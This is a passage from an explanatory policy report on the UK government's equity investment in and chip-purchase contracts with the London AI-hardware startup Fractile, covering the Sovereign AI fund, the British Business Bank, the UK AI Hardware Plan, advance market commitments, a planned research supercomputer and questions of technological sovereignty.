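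Companies that receive investment also get visa decisions within one working day, and the fund repays some of the cost of recruiting researchers from abroad. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* describes a procurement scheme in which public bodies set problems for startups to solve. The scheme is worth up to £100 million, apparently before the Budget increase. One of the first four challenges is to make public supercomputers more efficient, including by trying new types of hardware. Suppliers keep their intellectual property.

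Fractile has more than £500 million in new funding, so visa help and a route to government customers are probably worth more to it than free GPU time. It needs specialists who are scarce in Britain, and a government installation could help show other buyers that its chips run reliably.

### The portfolio

By August 2026, Sovereign AI had bought shares in five companies and given computing time to six others. Its first investment was in Callosum, a London company whose software makes different types of chips work together. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) named two more in May: Ineffable Intelligence, which is developing new learning algorithms, and Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design medicines. Its fifth investment was in OLIX.

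At least four more investments followed in the autumn. Tech.eu's *The UK government's £500M VC fund invests in UK security startup Augur* (2026) reported one in October. In November, the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026) announced an investment in Potential Sciences, a chemistry company, six days before Fractile's. The investment in Agon, which builds simulated battlefields for testing military AI, came 12 days after Fractile's.

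| Company | Announced | Funding round |
|---|---|---|
| Callosum | April 2026 | Amount not given at launch |
| OLIX | July 2026 | At least $100 million |
| Potential Sciences | November 2026 | Eight figures, seed |
| Fractile | November 2026 | $720 million, Series C |
| Agon | November 2026 | $70 million, Series A |

Tendrils may be another. The Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) lists it with Fractile, OLIX and Callosum as hardware companies supported through Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank, but doesn't say which of the two invested in which company.

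Sovereign AI owns shares in both Fractile and OLIX, which are direct competitors. A private venture firm would usually avoid this, because startups share confidential plans with their investors and don't want those plans to reach a rival. A government that wants Britain to have at least one successful maker of inference chips has better reasons to invest in both, because backing two designs improves the odds. Callosum's software could be useful whichever of them succeeds. But the fund then needs to keep each company's information away from the people who deal with the other, which is difficult in a small team.

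### A $720 million round for an early-stage fund

In August, and again six days before the Fractile announcement, the government described Sovereign AI as an investor in "promising early-stage AI companies", although Fractile was raising a Series C at a valuation of $7 billion. The fund's website is inconsistent about the stages it invests in. It lists "Pre-Seed to Growth", which would include Fractile, but the same page also offers "early-stage equity investment of up to £10M".

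Fractile is still at an early stage in that it has no product on sale and its design may not work. Chip companies need far more money than most software companies before they can sell anything, so the size of a funding round is a weaker sign of their maturity. Sovereign AI has also backed another large company, Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, and had raised $600 million from outside investors a year earlier.

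The stronger objection is that the fund's money buys such a small stake in a round this large. *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal* (Wraight, 2026) gives the fund's typical investment as around £1 million to £10 million, though the description that the fund's website supplies to search engines gives a figure of up to £20 million. The table shows the stake that £10 million would have bought in two of the November rounds at the announced valuations.

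| | Share of the round | Stake in the company |
|---|---|---|
| Agon | 19% | 3.0% |
| Fractile | 1.9% | 0.2% |

An investment of £10 million could help determine whether Agon's round reaches its target, and would make the fund a shareholder the founders listen to. At Fractile, the other investors could easily have replaced the fund's money. The fund would also make less money if Fractile succeeded. To return ten times the original investment, before allowing for new shares issued later, Agon would have to be worth $4.5 billion and Fractile $70 billion.

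Sovereign AI may have invested much more than usual in Fractile. Wraight notes that the fund makes allowances for each company's circumstances, and it would be odd for ministers to announce a 0.2% stake. But each extra £10 million for Fractile could instead have funded an investment in a younger company at the top of the fund's usual range.

At the launch, Wise described a different arrangement for large rounds, in which Sovereign AI would introduce its companies to leading investors and give them "a hotline to the British Business Bank". Under that plan, Sovereign AI would find companies early and the bank would help finance their growth. With Fractile, both invested in the same late round, and the government has published nothing to suggest that Sovereign AI had invested in the company before.

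### The British Business Bank

The government set up the British Business Bank in 2014. It does not take deposits, and much of its work has nothing to do with technology. Under one of its main schemes, an ordinary bank lends to a small business and the British Business Bank covers 70% of the loss if the borrower cannot repay. The lender still loses 30%, so it has a reason to check the borrower carefully.

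The 2025 spending review raised the bank's total financial capacity to £25.6 billion and planned for it to invest about £2.5 billion a year. At that rate, the bank invests an amount equal to Sovereign AI's original £500 million about every ten weeks. A £50 million stake in Fractile would be 2% of the bank's investment for a year, but five times Sovereign AI's usual maximum. If the public stake is worth more than about £20 million, most of it probably came from the bank.

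The bank does most of its venture investing through private funds, whose managers choose the companies. British Patient Capital, a subsidiary the bank started in 2018 with £2.5 billion, mainly invests this way. This spreads the risk over hundreds of companies and leaves the choices to specialists who also answer to other investors. It costs more than investing directly, because venture managers commonly charge about 2% a year and keep a fifth of the profits.

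The bank invested in Fractile directly, which means it chose the company itself and owns the shares without a fund manager in between. It has invested this way regularly since 2021, when the government gave it £375 million to invest alongside private investors in companies that do a lot of research. Direct investment saves on fees, but the bank must either judge for itself whether a chip design is worth $7 billion or rely on the judgment of the investors who led the round.

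The bank has a lower financial target than private venture funds. Broadly, its investments as a whole must earn at least what the government pays to borrow. A private fund might aim to triple its investors' money in ten years, a return of 11.6% a year. The lower target lets the bank wait longer and support companies that private investors consider too slow. It also gives the bank less reason to refuse an expensive deal, although in Fractile's case the bank could at least see what private investors were willing to pay.

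The British Business Bank's record in technology is hard to judge. During the pandemic, it ran a scheme called the Future Fund, which lent £1.14 billion to 1,190 companies and allowed the loans to turn into shares. Any company that met the conditions and found matching private money could take part, so the results are little evidence of the bank's skill at choosing investments. Its venture holdings rose sharply in value during the technology boom of 2021 and fell when the boom ended. Many of its direct investments, such as its stake in the quantum-computing company Oxford Quantum Circuits, are in businesses that will need several more years to show whether they can succeed.

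The bank's main contribution alongside Sovereign AI is its ability to keep investing. Fractile will probably need more money for full production. If it raised another £500 million, an investor with 1% of the company would have to put in £5 million to keep that share, and the bank could afford many times that amount. The Cabinet Office gives much the same reason for the bank's involvement, saying it will help Fractile get the long-term capital it needs to grow in Britain.

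### Do the two decide separately?

Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank have separate staff and formally make separate decisions. The bank is a company with its own board. Ministers set its objectives and provide its capital, but its managers choose the investments. Its chief investment officer, Leandros Kalisperas, and Joséphine Kant of Sovereign AI commented separately on the Fractile deal.

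In practice they work closely together. At the launch Wise said that Sovereign AI was already working with the bank "hand in glove", and the following month the two appeared as co-investors in Ineffable Intelligence. They very likely discussed Fractile too, which is sensible because both need to understand the same difficult technology. But it means that their both investing is weaker evidence of Fractile's quality than two independent decisions would be, especially as both use taxpayers' money to pursue the same government's aims.

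### The rules for buying shares with public money

A government that buys shares in a company can give that company an unfair advantage, for example by paying more than the shares are worth. The main safeguard is the Subsidy Control Act 2022, which replaced the European Union's state-aid rules in most of the UK after Brexit. Under the Act, financial help from a public body counts as a subsidy only if, among other conditions, it gives a business better terms than the business could reasonably have expected on the market.

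The simplest way to show that a government investment is not a subsidy is to invest on the same terms as private investors. The private investors should buy at the same time and price, take the same risks and put in a substantial share of the money. Sovereign AI says it matches private investors' terms. There seems to be a strong case that the Fractile investment was not a subsidy, because at least 25 private investors took part in the round and three of the four lead investors were new to the company.

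However, paying the same price as private investors isn't enough if their shares carry protections that the state's do not. Private investors may also accept a higher price because they expect other government support. In December, less than a month after announcing the investment, the state promised to buy chips from Fractile. If the private investors knew during the negotiations that this was likely, the price they accepted partly reflected public help. The share purchase would not necessarily be a subsidy, but the private price would be a less independent test.

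Free computing time can count as a subsidy even when buying shares in the same startup does not, because no ordinary supplier would give it away. A public body that gives a subsidy normally has to show, among other things, that the subsidy serves a public purpose, changes what the company does and is no larger than necessary.

Disclosures under the Act are also a poor source of information about share purchases. Public bodies must normally enter subsidies of more than £100,000 in a public database, usually within three months. An investment on market terms is not a subsidy, so if Sovereign AI paid a fair market price for its Fractile shares, the Act does not require it to publish that price.

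A second set of rules protects the taxpayer. Each department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers to Parliament for its spending. Treasury guidance requires the officer to check that a proposal is within the department's legal powers, meets the standards expected of public spending, offers good value and can work in practice. An accounting officer who thinks a proposal fails one of these tests should ask the minister for a written instruction before going ahead. The government normally publishes these instructions.

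The value test is broader than the one in the Subsidy Control Act. A department could pay the market price for Fractile's shares and still fail the value test if another use of the money would have done more good, or if the company would have done just as well without public investment. The government's announcement mentions neither test. It also leaves out the type of shares the two public investors bought, the price they paid and any rights they received.

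According to Wraight, the government does not comment on the size of individual investments because it considers the figures commercially sensitive. EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* reported the same policy when the fund had invested in only three companies. Secrecy is easy to justify during negotiations, when other investors could use the information to bargain. The case is weaker once a round has closed, though the fund might argue that disclosure would lead the next startup to ask for as much as the last one got.

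Anyone can ask for the figure under the Freedom of Information Act. The government may refuse if publication would harm commercial interests and the public interest in keeping the figure secret outweighs the public interest in releasing it. The person who asked can take a refusal to the information commissioner, who can order the government to release the figure.

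## What is the UK's plan for AI hardware, and where does the deal fit?

The government supports companies like Fractile by buying shares in them, paying for research, training engineers, funding test sites and buying chips for public supercomputers. Ministers brought these measures together in the *UK AI Hardware Plan* on 8 June 2026. The plan covers AI chips and the parts that surround them, such as sensors, optical links and power electronics.

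The government wants to build AI hardware companies in Britain that can compete worldwide, get British technology into as many AI systems as possible, and make Britain one of the best places to develop and sell new hardware. Foreign companies that do this work in Britain also count towards these aims. The government has chosen to concentrate on areas where Britain is already strong, such as chip design, rather than copy every part of the supply chain.

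The case for spending public money is that private investors and customers often hold back at the same time. A chip company needs a lot of money before it has anything to sell, but investors want to see customers first, and customers want to see the chip working in a real system. The plan therefore offers help at four stages, which the government calls develop, demonstrate, deploy and scale.

### Where the £1.1 billion goes

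The table combines the sums in the plan with a breakdown of the supercomputer budget from *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to organisations that might host the machine.

| Part of the plan | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer: advance market commitment for new inference chips | £150 million | 13% |
| Supercomputer: further specialised hardware | £250 million | 22% |
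| Supercomputer: established suppliers' hardware, data centre and infrastructure | £350 million | 31% |
| British Business Bank's investment in a new venture fund | Up to £150 million | 13% |
| Hardware innovation and testing | £120 million | 11% |
| Skills | £80 million | 7% |
| Hardware security research | £18 million | 2% |
| Total | £1,118 million | |

Ministers describe the £1.1 billion as public and private money, but they have not published how much comes from each. The sums listed in the plan add up to more than £1.1 billion, and all of them appear to come from government departments, public research bodies and the state-owned British Business Bank. *UK chip plans an appetizing recipe*, an article from the American think tank CEPA, treats the whole amount as public money, which is probably right. The venture fund should attract private investors, but the plan lists only the bank's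 contribution to it.

The plan's £1.1 billion total also excludes Sovereign AI's £500 million, since including it would bring the total to more than £1.6 billion. The two amounts can therefore be added without counting anything twice. However, the Cabinet Office listed the investment in Fractile among the plan's achievements in its December progress report, so a reader who relies on that report might count the investment twice.

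Two-thirds of the plan's money is for one supercomputer. Almost a third of the total is for that machine's building and its hardware from an established supplier, which leaves £400 million for newer kinds of chip. The government has not named the supplier, but Nvidia and AMD are the obvious candidates. Some of the £750 million may not be new money, because ministers had already promised more than £1 billion for the AI Research Resource in 2025.

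Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding* points out that the plan does not require the government to buy chips from companies based in Britain. Trade agreements are probably part of the reason, as they generally oblige British public bodies to treat suppliers from partner countries fairly. The £150 million commitment went entirely to British companies, but foreign ones may be able to compete for the next £250 million.

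The venture fund will invest in British hardware companies. Playground Global, a Silicon Valley investment firm, manages the fund and is opening its first office outside the United States to run it. The British Business Bank's commitment is the largest it has made to a single fund. Playground chooses which companies the fund invests in, whereas the bank chose Fractile itself.

The skills money is meant to address a forecast shortage of 10,400 workers in the British chip industry by 2030, assuming the industry grows by 7% a year. The largest part, £48 million, pays for undergraduate bursaries, teaching fellowships and visits to schools. New bursaries rise from 300 in the 2025–26 academic year to 400 the next year and 500 the year after. Another £12 million pays for a doctoral training centre in chip design, and £20 million pays for extra support for 500 doctoral students. Students who start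 a degree in 2026 will not graduate before 2029, so Fractile will have to find engineers for its first chip elsewhere.

### What changed from the 2023 strategy?

Britain already had a semiconductor strategy, published in May 2023. It promised up to £1 billion over ten years for chips of all kinds, with an emphasis on design, research and compound semiconductors, which use materials other than plain silicon. CEPA argues that the strategy reused existing funds and had no convincing way to turn good research into commercial success.

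The new plan is narrower than the old strategy and involves faster spending. If the government spends the £1.1 billion by March 2030, when the supercomputer should be complete, it will spend a little under £300 million a year, compared with £100 million under the old strategy. Excluding the established hardware and the data centre, it will spend about £200 million a year.

The government now plans to buy the chips, which is a larger change. Grants help a company make a prototype, but a customer gives it revenue and a working installation to show other buyers. CEPA welcomes this part of the plan because young hardware companies often fail when no customer is willing to buy first. But it warns that purchasing could do little good if officials are slow, or favour companies with political connections over those with the best technology.

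Neither British programme is large by international standards. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $52.8 billion, mostly to help companies build factories. The whole AI Hardware Plan is worth about $1.5 billion, less than 3% of the American sum. The plan can still matter to a company like Fractile because designing a chip costs far less than building a factory to make it.

### How does an advance market commitment work?

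In an advance market commitment, a buyer promises to purchase a product that does not exist yet if it turns out to be good enough. The buyer is supposed to pay only for a result, whereas the money in a research grant is spent even if the work fails.

The British version began in November 2025. In *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Narayan (2025) promised that the government would spend up to £100 million on British companies' AI chips for public supercomputers, once the chips met a performance benchmark. The government had not yet named a supplier, and the promise was subject to due diligence. Investors could take it as a sign that there would be a customer, but no company could demand payment.

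The buyer then has to define "good enough". For an inference chip, a useful specification states the AI model, the length of the text, the number of users and the speed each user should get. Leaving one out can lead the buyer to choose the wrong chip. The B200 in the earlier example produces about 22,500 tokens a second when it serves 280 people, but each person gets only 80 a second. A benchmark based on total output would favour a chip like that even if the government wanted one that could finish a single long answer quickly. The specification also needs limits on power and price, because a supplier could otherwise reach almost any total speed by delivering more chips.

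The buyer then has to decide when to choose suppliers. It can offer to pay any company that passes the test, which keeps more companies competing but leaves each of them unsure of a sale. Or it can sign contracts with chosen suppliers in advance, giving them more certainty but making the buyer depend on its own judgment of unfinished products. The British government chose three suppliers before the machine that will use their hardware had been built.

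The supplier then makes and installs the hardware, and the buyer runs the agreed tests. In the simplest arrangement, the buyer pays only after the hardware passes. Contracts for unfinished technology often include earlier payments too, for example when the first samples arrive, because the supplier has to pay the foundry long before it can deliver a system.

The payment terms determine who loses money if the chip falls short. Suppose the government agrees to pay £50 million only if the chip passes a final test. If the chip is too slow, the government keeps the £50 million and the company's investors bear the cost of the failed work. If the government had paid 30% in advance, it would lose £15 million unless it could get the money back. If the chip works but arrives late, researchers have to wait for the machine, and the contract may or may not require the supplier to compensate the government.

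The taxpayer could lose money even if the chip arrives on time and passes the test, because competing chips improve quickly. Nvidia's Rubin has 2.75 times the memory bandwidth of the B200, the generation before it. A specification that looked demanding in 2026 could be ordinary by 2028, and the government would still have to buy hardware that met it. A buyer can guard against this by comparing the chip with the best alternative on the delivery date, but that makes the sale less certain and the promise less valuable to the supplier's investors.

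### The vaccine precedent

Governments first used an advance market commitment on a large scale for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in young children. Drug companies had little reason to build factories for the poorest countries, which could not afford the prices that rich countries paid. In 2009 the Gates Foundation and five countries, including Britain, promised $1.5 billion to change that.

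The donors set the requirements for the vaccine in advance, including which strains it had to cover and how health workers would give it. They also set the price a company would receive, which was $7 a dose at first and then no more than $3.50 for the rest of a ten-year supply agreement. A company's share of the $1.5 billion depended on how much of the annual target of 200 million doses it promised to supply. A company that offered 30 million doses a year could claim 15% of the fund, or $225 million. That was enough to pay the extra $3.50 on about 64 million of the 300 million doses it would supply over ten years.

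This worked well for a product whose value was stable. A vaccine that protected a child in 2010 would protect another child in 2018, so the donors could write one specification and keep it. The vaccines were also in late development or already in use in rich countries, so the money mainly encouraged companies to build more capacity. Fractile's task is harder because it still has to finish its chip, and the standard it needs to beat keeps rising.

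*UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* (Smyth and Heikkilä, 2025) reports that ministers modelled the chip promise on Britain's purchases of COVID vaccines. In 2020 the government signed contracts with several named companies before their trials had finished. It ordered more than it needed because it expected some vaccines to fail, and it accepted that it might not recover some of the early payments. Choosing three chip companies with different designs follows the same logic. But the case for accepting similar losses on a research computer is much weaker, because in a pandemic the government had a good reason to pay for speed.

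### The contracts of December 2026

The government's contracts with Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, announced on 6 December, use up £146.8 million, or 98%, of the £150 million set aside in June. Officials had planned to award the money in the summer and repeated that timetable in late July, so the contracts came at least two months late. The reorganisation that broke up the science department in the meantime may have caused some of the delay.

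The government does not appear to have published the amount for each company, the delivery dates in the contracts or the penalties for missing them. An equal split would give each company £48.9 million (about $65 million), roughly a quarter of the $250 million order Fractile has discussed with Anthropic. The real split could be very different, because the companies sell different kinds of system.

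£146.8 million would buy 5.6 megawatts of computing capacity at the price of Anthropic's TPU systems, which is about $35 million per megawatt. New hardware from small companies will probably cost more at first, so the government may get less, but the money is still enough for a working installation and not just a few sample chips.

It is also unclear whether the benchmark still applies. In 2025 Narayan made the purchase conditional on reaching it. In December the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade said the contracts would help companies bring their ideas "out of the lab". It announced their full value but no test that companies must pass to receive it. The contracts may well contain one. If they don't, much of the money works like a development grant, and the taxpayer carries the technical risk that an advance market commitment is meant to leave with the company.

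Reynolds expects the purchases to create more than 450 jobs in Britain, along with apprenticeships and student placements. The £146.8 million comes to about £326,000 a job, but the government also gets computers for its money, so this figure isn't the cost of creating a job. Some of the jobs would probably have existed anyway, since Fractile was planning to expand before it won a contract.

### Lumai's different approach

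Lumai, one of the three suppliers, is an Oxford company that calculates with light. In a typical optical processor, the brightness of a beam represents a number, and a filter that lets through part of the beam represents one of the model's weights. The light that gets through represents their product. A detector collects many such beams and adds up the products. Lumai sends its beams through three-dimensional space to do many multiplications at once.

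Light can do the multiplying with very little energy. ARIA's *Scaling Compute*, which describes the research programme testing Lumai's hardware, reports the company's claims of 50 times higher speed and 90% lower power consumption in data centres. Those figures depend heavily on what the comparison includes, because an optical system still needs electronics to convert numbers to light and back, and still has to fetch the weights and key-value cache from memory.

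Lumai's faster arithmetic should help most with prefill and Fractile's faster memory with decode, so their hardware could work together on the same request. For Llama 3 70B, a prompt of about 131,000 tokens would produce 42.9 GB of cache to move from Lumai's system to Fractile's. Transferring it over a 50 GB-per-second link would take just under a second, a small delay before an answer that takes minutes.

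### A supercomputer without a site

The three companies' hardware will go into a new supercomputer for the AI Research Resource, which researchers, public bodies and startups use free of charge. The service already includes Isambard-AI and Cambridge's Dawn, and the government is adding a second Cambridge machine called Zenith.

The new machine is "heterogeneous", meaning it combines several types of chip. Established AI chips will form what officials call a spine, which can handle ordinary work, including training. Separate modules of specialised inference hardware will connect to it, and a quantum computer may be added later. A software layer will assign each part of a job to particular hardware. Sovereign AI's first investment, Callosum, makes this type of software.

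This design limits the damage if one supplier fails, because researchers could still use the spine and the other modules. It also makes the software harder to write. If moving work to Fractile's chips takes weeks of effort, researchers may leave those chips idle and queue for familiar ones, even if Fractile's are faster.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned to open the machine in two phases. The first, due in early 2028, includes the hardware from the advance market commitment and needs up to 10 megawatts of power. The second, in the 2029–30 financial year, would add the further £250 million of specialised hardware and bring the total power needed to between 20 and 30 megawatts.

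At the end of July 2026 the government had not chosen a site and was still asking universities and other research organisations whether they could provide the space, power and cooling, with replies due by 10 August. That left about a year and a half to choose a host, prepare the building and install three kinds of untried hardware. An organisation with a data centre and spare power could do this in time, but a new building would be difficult to finish. The host could also have until December 2028, most of a year after the first phase opens, to obtain its security certificates. This may restrict the data researchers can put on the machine at the start.

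So Fractile could deliver its chips on time and find nowhere to install them. A well-written contract would cover this case. Otherwise, Fractile might have to store the finished hardware and wait to be paid while newer chips came onto the market.

The £750 million may not cover the cost of running the machine, because officials said they might set a further budget for that. Running continuously at 25 megawatts, the machine would use about 219 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, which would cost about £44 million if the price were 20p a kilowatt-hour. More efficient chips would lower that annual bill, which is a good reason to include power consumption in the tests that suppliers must pass.

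### The Scaling Inference Lab and the Durham machine

A company with a working chip still has to show that the chip works inside a full system. Large AI companies build most of these systems for themselves, and a startup can't simply fit its chip into one. The Scaling Inference Lab is meant to fill this gap. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which also funded some of Fractile's early work, has put £50 million into the lab.

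IT Brief UK's *CommonAI wins GBP £16m grant for new AI inference lab* (2026) reported the start of the project in February. CommonAI, a non-profit company, runs the lab inside working data centres. It builds complete racks of AI hardware, each with one unproven technology, and lets outside users run real models on them. The engineers compare the whole system with products already on the market. Because only one major part is unproven, they have a better chance of telling whether it caused a gain in speed or a failure.

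ARIA lists four partners. Lumai is testing optical computing, and Callosum is testing its software for mixed hardware. Oriole Networks, a London company, is working on optical switches that can change the connections between chips within billionths of a second. Quettaflop AI is testing a way to divide a model into stages that run on different chips. ARIA pays to assemble and test the systems, and partners must match its support with money or technical work.

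Fractile isn't on the list, and the lab may not suit it very well. Suraj Bramhavar, who runs the ARIA programme behind the lab, wants to cut costs with low-power chips and open-source interfaces, which should make it easier to combine parts from different suppliers. He contrasts this with the industry's habit of building tightly integrated systems from one company's technology. Fractile designs its own memory, logic, systems and software to work together, so its approach is closer to the one the lab was set up to challenge. Fractile could still provide a rack for comparison, but the lab would learn less from replacing the rack's parts one at a time.

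In December the Cabinet Office raised the government's additional contribution to the lab from £20 million to £25 million. It also announced £9.8 million for the AIRR Foundry, a specialist supercomputer at Durham University where British companies can show their hardware to customers and investors. The Foundry suits a nearly finished product like Fractile's better than the lab does. The Foundry's main value would be independent results on ordinary AI work, which no customer can get from Fractile today.

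The Scaling Inference Lab will also help run the efficiency challenge in Sovereign AI's procurement scheme, according to the fund's *Making procurement work for Britain’s AI startups*. A company could start with a small project there and later compete for a place in the large machine.

### What did the October Budget add?

The chancellor, John Healey, presented the Budget on 28 October 2026, two weeks before the Fractile announcement. It contained more than £700 million for AI, most of it for security. Koopman and HM Treasury between them list about £480 million for biosecurity, cyber defence, the AI Security Institute and a unit to deal with AI systems that escape their controls.

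The support for chips was much smaller. Healey confirmed new chip design work in Edinburgh and another £60 million for Sovereign AI, which can invest in several fields besides hardware. Even if Sovereign AI invested all of that money in chip companies, the total with the £18 million chip design academy would be £78 million, about 11% of the AI package.

One of the security measures, an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, could still affect Fractile. The institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and Goodwin expects it to use Fractile's chips through the AI Research Resource. Testing a model means running it repeatedly on difficult tasks, so the institute would benefit from fast inference and could give Fractile the detailed feedback that a young supplier needs.

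### How the parts are meant to help one company

Equity, purchasing and testing help a company like Fractile in different ways. Selling shares raises money before the company has a product. A purchase contract may bring in no money until the hardware works, but it gives investors some evidence that customers exist. Test results then help persuade buyers who have no political reason to choose a British supplier.

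The plan presents these as steps from a tested prototype to a first sale and then to growth, but Fractile has taken them in a different order.

| Date | Fractile's progress | Public support |
|---|---|---|
| By 2024 | Early research | $6.3 million from ARIA, according to Song |
| November 2026 | $720 million Series C | Shares bought by Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank |
| December 2026 | Prototypes, no product on sale | A share of the £146.8 million contracts |
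| Second half of 2027 | Planned start of volume production | None announced for this stage |
| Early 2028 | First public installation | First phase of the supercomputer |
| 2029–30 | Possible second order | £250 million purchase of specialised hardware |

The government awarded the contracts late, which helps to explain why investors agreed to a $7 billion valuation before Fractile had a signed contract. If the government had awarded them in the summer, Fractile could have shown investors one before it started issuing Series C shares in September. Investors may have known that an award was likely, but they did not need a signed contract to invest.

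The purchase is now more useful to Fractile as a reference for other customers than as a source of cash. An equal share of the contracts would be worth 9% of what the company raised in November. A public installation that ran reliably for a year would show that the hardware works in regular use, and other large buyers could ask the researchers who use it. If that went well, the government would benefit as both a shareholder and a customer.

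Testing is the weakest part of the plan so far. Two days after the contracts, the Cabinet Office announced that the plan had "delivered" more than £300 million in six months. Its list of achievements includes the new contracts, though the hardware is not due to start running until early 2028. Lumai's technology is already in the Scaling Inference Lab, but Fractile has no published benchmark and is not known to be in a public test programme. Officials may have seen private results when they chose Fractile.

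Fractile has little time to absorb further delays. It hopes to increase production in the second half of 2027, only months before the supercomputer's first phase is due, and it has already pushed back the date of its first chips by about a year. If it misses the first phase, it might still have a chance at the £250 million purchase that follows, but by then it might have to compete with Nvidia's inference hardware and with Cerebras, which already has systems in use.

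## Does the investment make Britain less dependent on foreign technology?

The investment makes Britain only slightly less dependent on foreign technology, at least for now. The funding round helps a promising British company keep designing chips in London and Bristol, but foreign factories will make those chips, and the state's shares don't entitle it to any of them.

The government went further in November, when the Cabinet Office said that anchoring such capabilities "on home soil" was safeguarding critical infrastructure and keeping British data secure. Owning shares in a chip designer does neither directly. Data security depends mostly on who runs the computers and software, rather than on who designed the chips.

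A chip can be British in several ways. A British company can own the design, people in Britain can do the design work, a factory in Britain can make the chip, or British users can be sure of getting it when they need it. A country can have one of these without the others. Arm, for example, designs processors in Cambridge, but the Japanese group SoftBank owns most of the company.

Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, gave the official definition of AI sovereignty in an April speech, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026). She said it means "reducing over dependencies" and gaining more control over the issues that matter most, while still buying the best foreign technology. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that the Sovereign AI fund was "not designed to replace foreign cloud providers" or make Britain self-sufficient (Hansard, *Sovereign AI Fund*, 2026). It would therefore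 be unfair to call the Fractile deal a failure just because the chip will contain foreign parts.

### Who owns Fractile?

Fractile is legally a British company. American investors sometimes ask a foreign startup to set up an American parent company, but there is no sign that Fractile has done so. The Series C shares that Nexithon Technologies described appeared in Companies House filings, so the investors seem to have bought shares in the British company directly.

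Investors in Fractile's two 2026 funding rounds, most of them American, probably own 26% to 30% of the company. The May investors paid $220 million for 18% to 22%, depending on whether the reported $1 billion valuation included the new money. The November share issue reduced their stake to between 16% and 20%, and the buyers of the new shares received about 10%.

These investors can't control Fractile without support from other shareholders. If they all voted together, they could block the most important decisions, which need a three-quarters majority. Song, the co-founder who now works at Nanjing University, may still own about a tenth of the company. Those shares would give him votes but no right to see Fractile's designs.

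Ministers see foreign investment as a strength. After the May round, Narayan said that British AI companies were "pulling in global investment while anchoring high value jobs" at home, according to City AM's *Fractile lands $220m as ministers hail ‘vote of confidence’ in UK AI*. That description is fair so far, but venture investors eventually want to turn their shares into cash by listing the company on a stock market or selling it. Few British companies could afford to buy a chip designer valued at $7 billion, so a sale would probably put Fractile in foreign hands.

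### Where do its people work?

Fractile does better on this test. It had about 80 staff in February 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies, and its main sites are in London and Bristol. That month it promised a new engineering facility in Bristol. Reuters' *UK chipmaker Fractile plans $136 million boost for AI chip production* (2026) reported that people there would assemble Fractile's chips into complete AI systems and the site would include a testing lab.

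This assembly work is useful to Britain because engineers who put the systems together learn how to repair and improve them, and British customers with strict security requirements could inspect the hardware before using it. But assembly is the last stage of production, and it can't start until the finished chips arrive from abroad.

Fractile has pledged to spend £100 million on its British operations over three years, or about £33 million a year. If an engineer costs £150,000 a year, including salary, taxes and equipment, that would pay for about 220 engineers, though some of the money will go on the building. The pledge equals 19% of the £539 million Series C, so Fractile could keep its promise and still spend most of its new money abroad. It will have to spend a lot there to pay its foundry and memory supplier.

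The company made the pledge before both of its 2026 funding rounds, so it may now spend more in Britain than it planned. It is also free to spend less, unless an unpublished contract binds it to the pledge.

Nexithon Technologies reports that Fractile is also hiring in Palo Alto, California, and in Taipei. Palo Alto is close to many AI developers and experienced chip designers, and staff in Taipei can deal with manufacturing problems in person. This hiring doesn't show that Fractile is leaving Britain, but the balance between its British and overseas operations could change as it grows, because the people who work with large customers often end up deciding what the next chip should do.

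### Where will the chips be made?

Fractile's chips will almost certainly be made abroad. Britain has chip factories, but none can make the most advanced logic dies, and none makes DRAM in volume. Fractile's reference to "Taiwan-based foundry partners" suggests that it will depend on Taiwan, as most of its competitors do. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's DRAM.

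In its hardware plan, the UK government accepted that small companies struggle to get access to leading-edge factories. It plans to build a network of trusted foundries through the UK Semiconductor Centre, a body that supports the industry, and to reach agreements with other countries on the use of their facilities. This could help Fractile get access to a factory, but the factories would still be overseas.

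The table compares the origins of Fractile's planned chip with those of an Nvidia GPU.

| | Nvidia GPU | Fractile's chip |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Mainly the United States | Mainly Britain |
| Logic die | Mainly Taiwan, some in Arizona | Taiwan, according to a job advert |
| Memory | HBM, mainly from South Korea | Custom DRAM, supplier not named |
| Complete systems | Mainly Asia and North America | Bristol, at least in part |

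A British buyer who chose Fractile over Nvidia would depend less on an American designer but just as much on Taiwan. If a blockade or an earthquake stopped production there, deliveries of both companies' chips would be disrupted. Fractile might suffer more, because Nvidia can also have chips made in Arizona and has far more influence over its suppliers. Moving a design to another foundry usually takes a year or more.

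Fractile also depends on the United States, whatever the nationality of its shareholders. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, supply much of the software that engineers use to design advanced chips. In May 2025 the American government restricted sales of such software to China, then lifted the restrictions about five weeks later. American export rules can also cover chips that a foreign factory makes with American tools. The American government has little reason to use these powers against Britain, but they can apply even to chips designed there.

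### Can Britain be sure of getting them?

The December purchase contracts improve access more than the shares do, because they should put Fractile's hardware in a British supercomputer. An installed chip keeps working even if the factory that made it closes, whereas a foreign cloud supplier can cut off a customer overnight. In the New Statesman article *Who owns the future?*, Darling cites American export controls that briefly denied users around the world access to Anthropic's most capable models.

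Britain can therefore become more resilient by installing enough hardware at home, whoever designed it. *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), from the foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argues that Britain should aim for enough domestic computing capacity to run its most important AI services, and should not try to match the United States or China. Fractile's chip is designed to run AI services and could make this cheaper. But Britain could also use Nvidia's GPUs, and with either chip it would still need a capable AI model that a foreign company or government could not withdraw.

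British buyers might not get priority in a supply shortage. Anthropic's possible order is worth more than Fractile's share of the government's contracts, so if Fractile could not make enough chips for both, it would have a strong commercial reason to supply Anthropic first. The government could have prevented this by writing a right to early delivery into its contract, but it has not said whether it did.

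### How could the government keep Fractile British?

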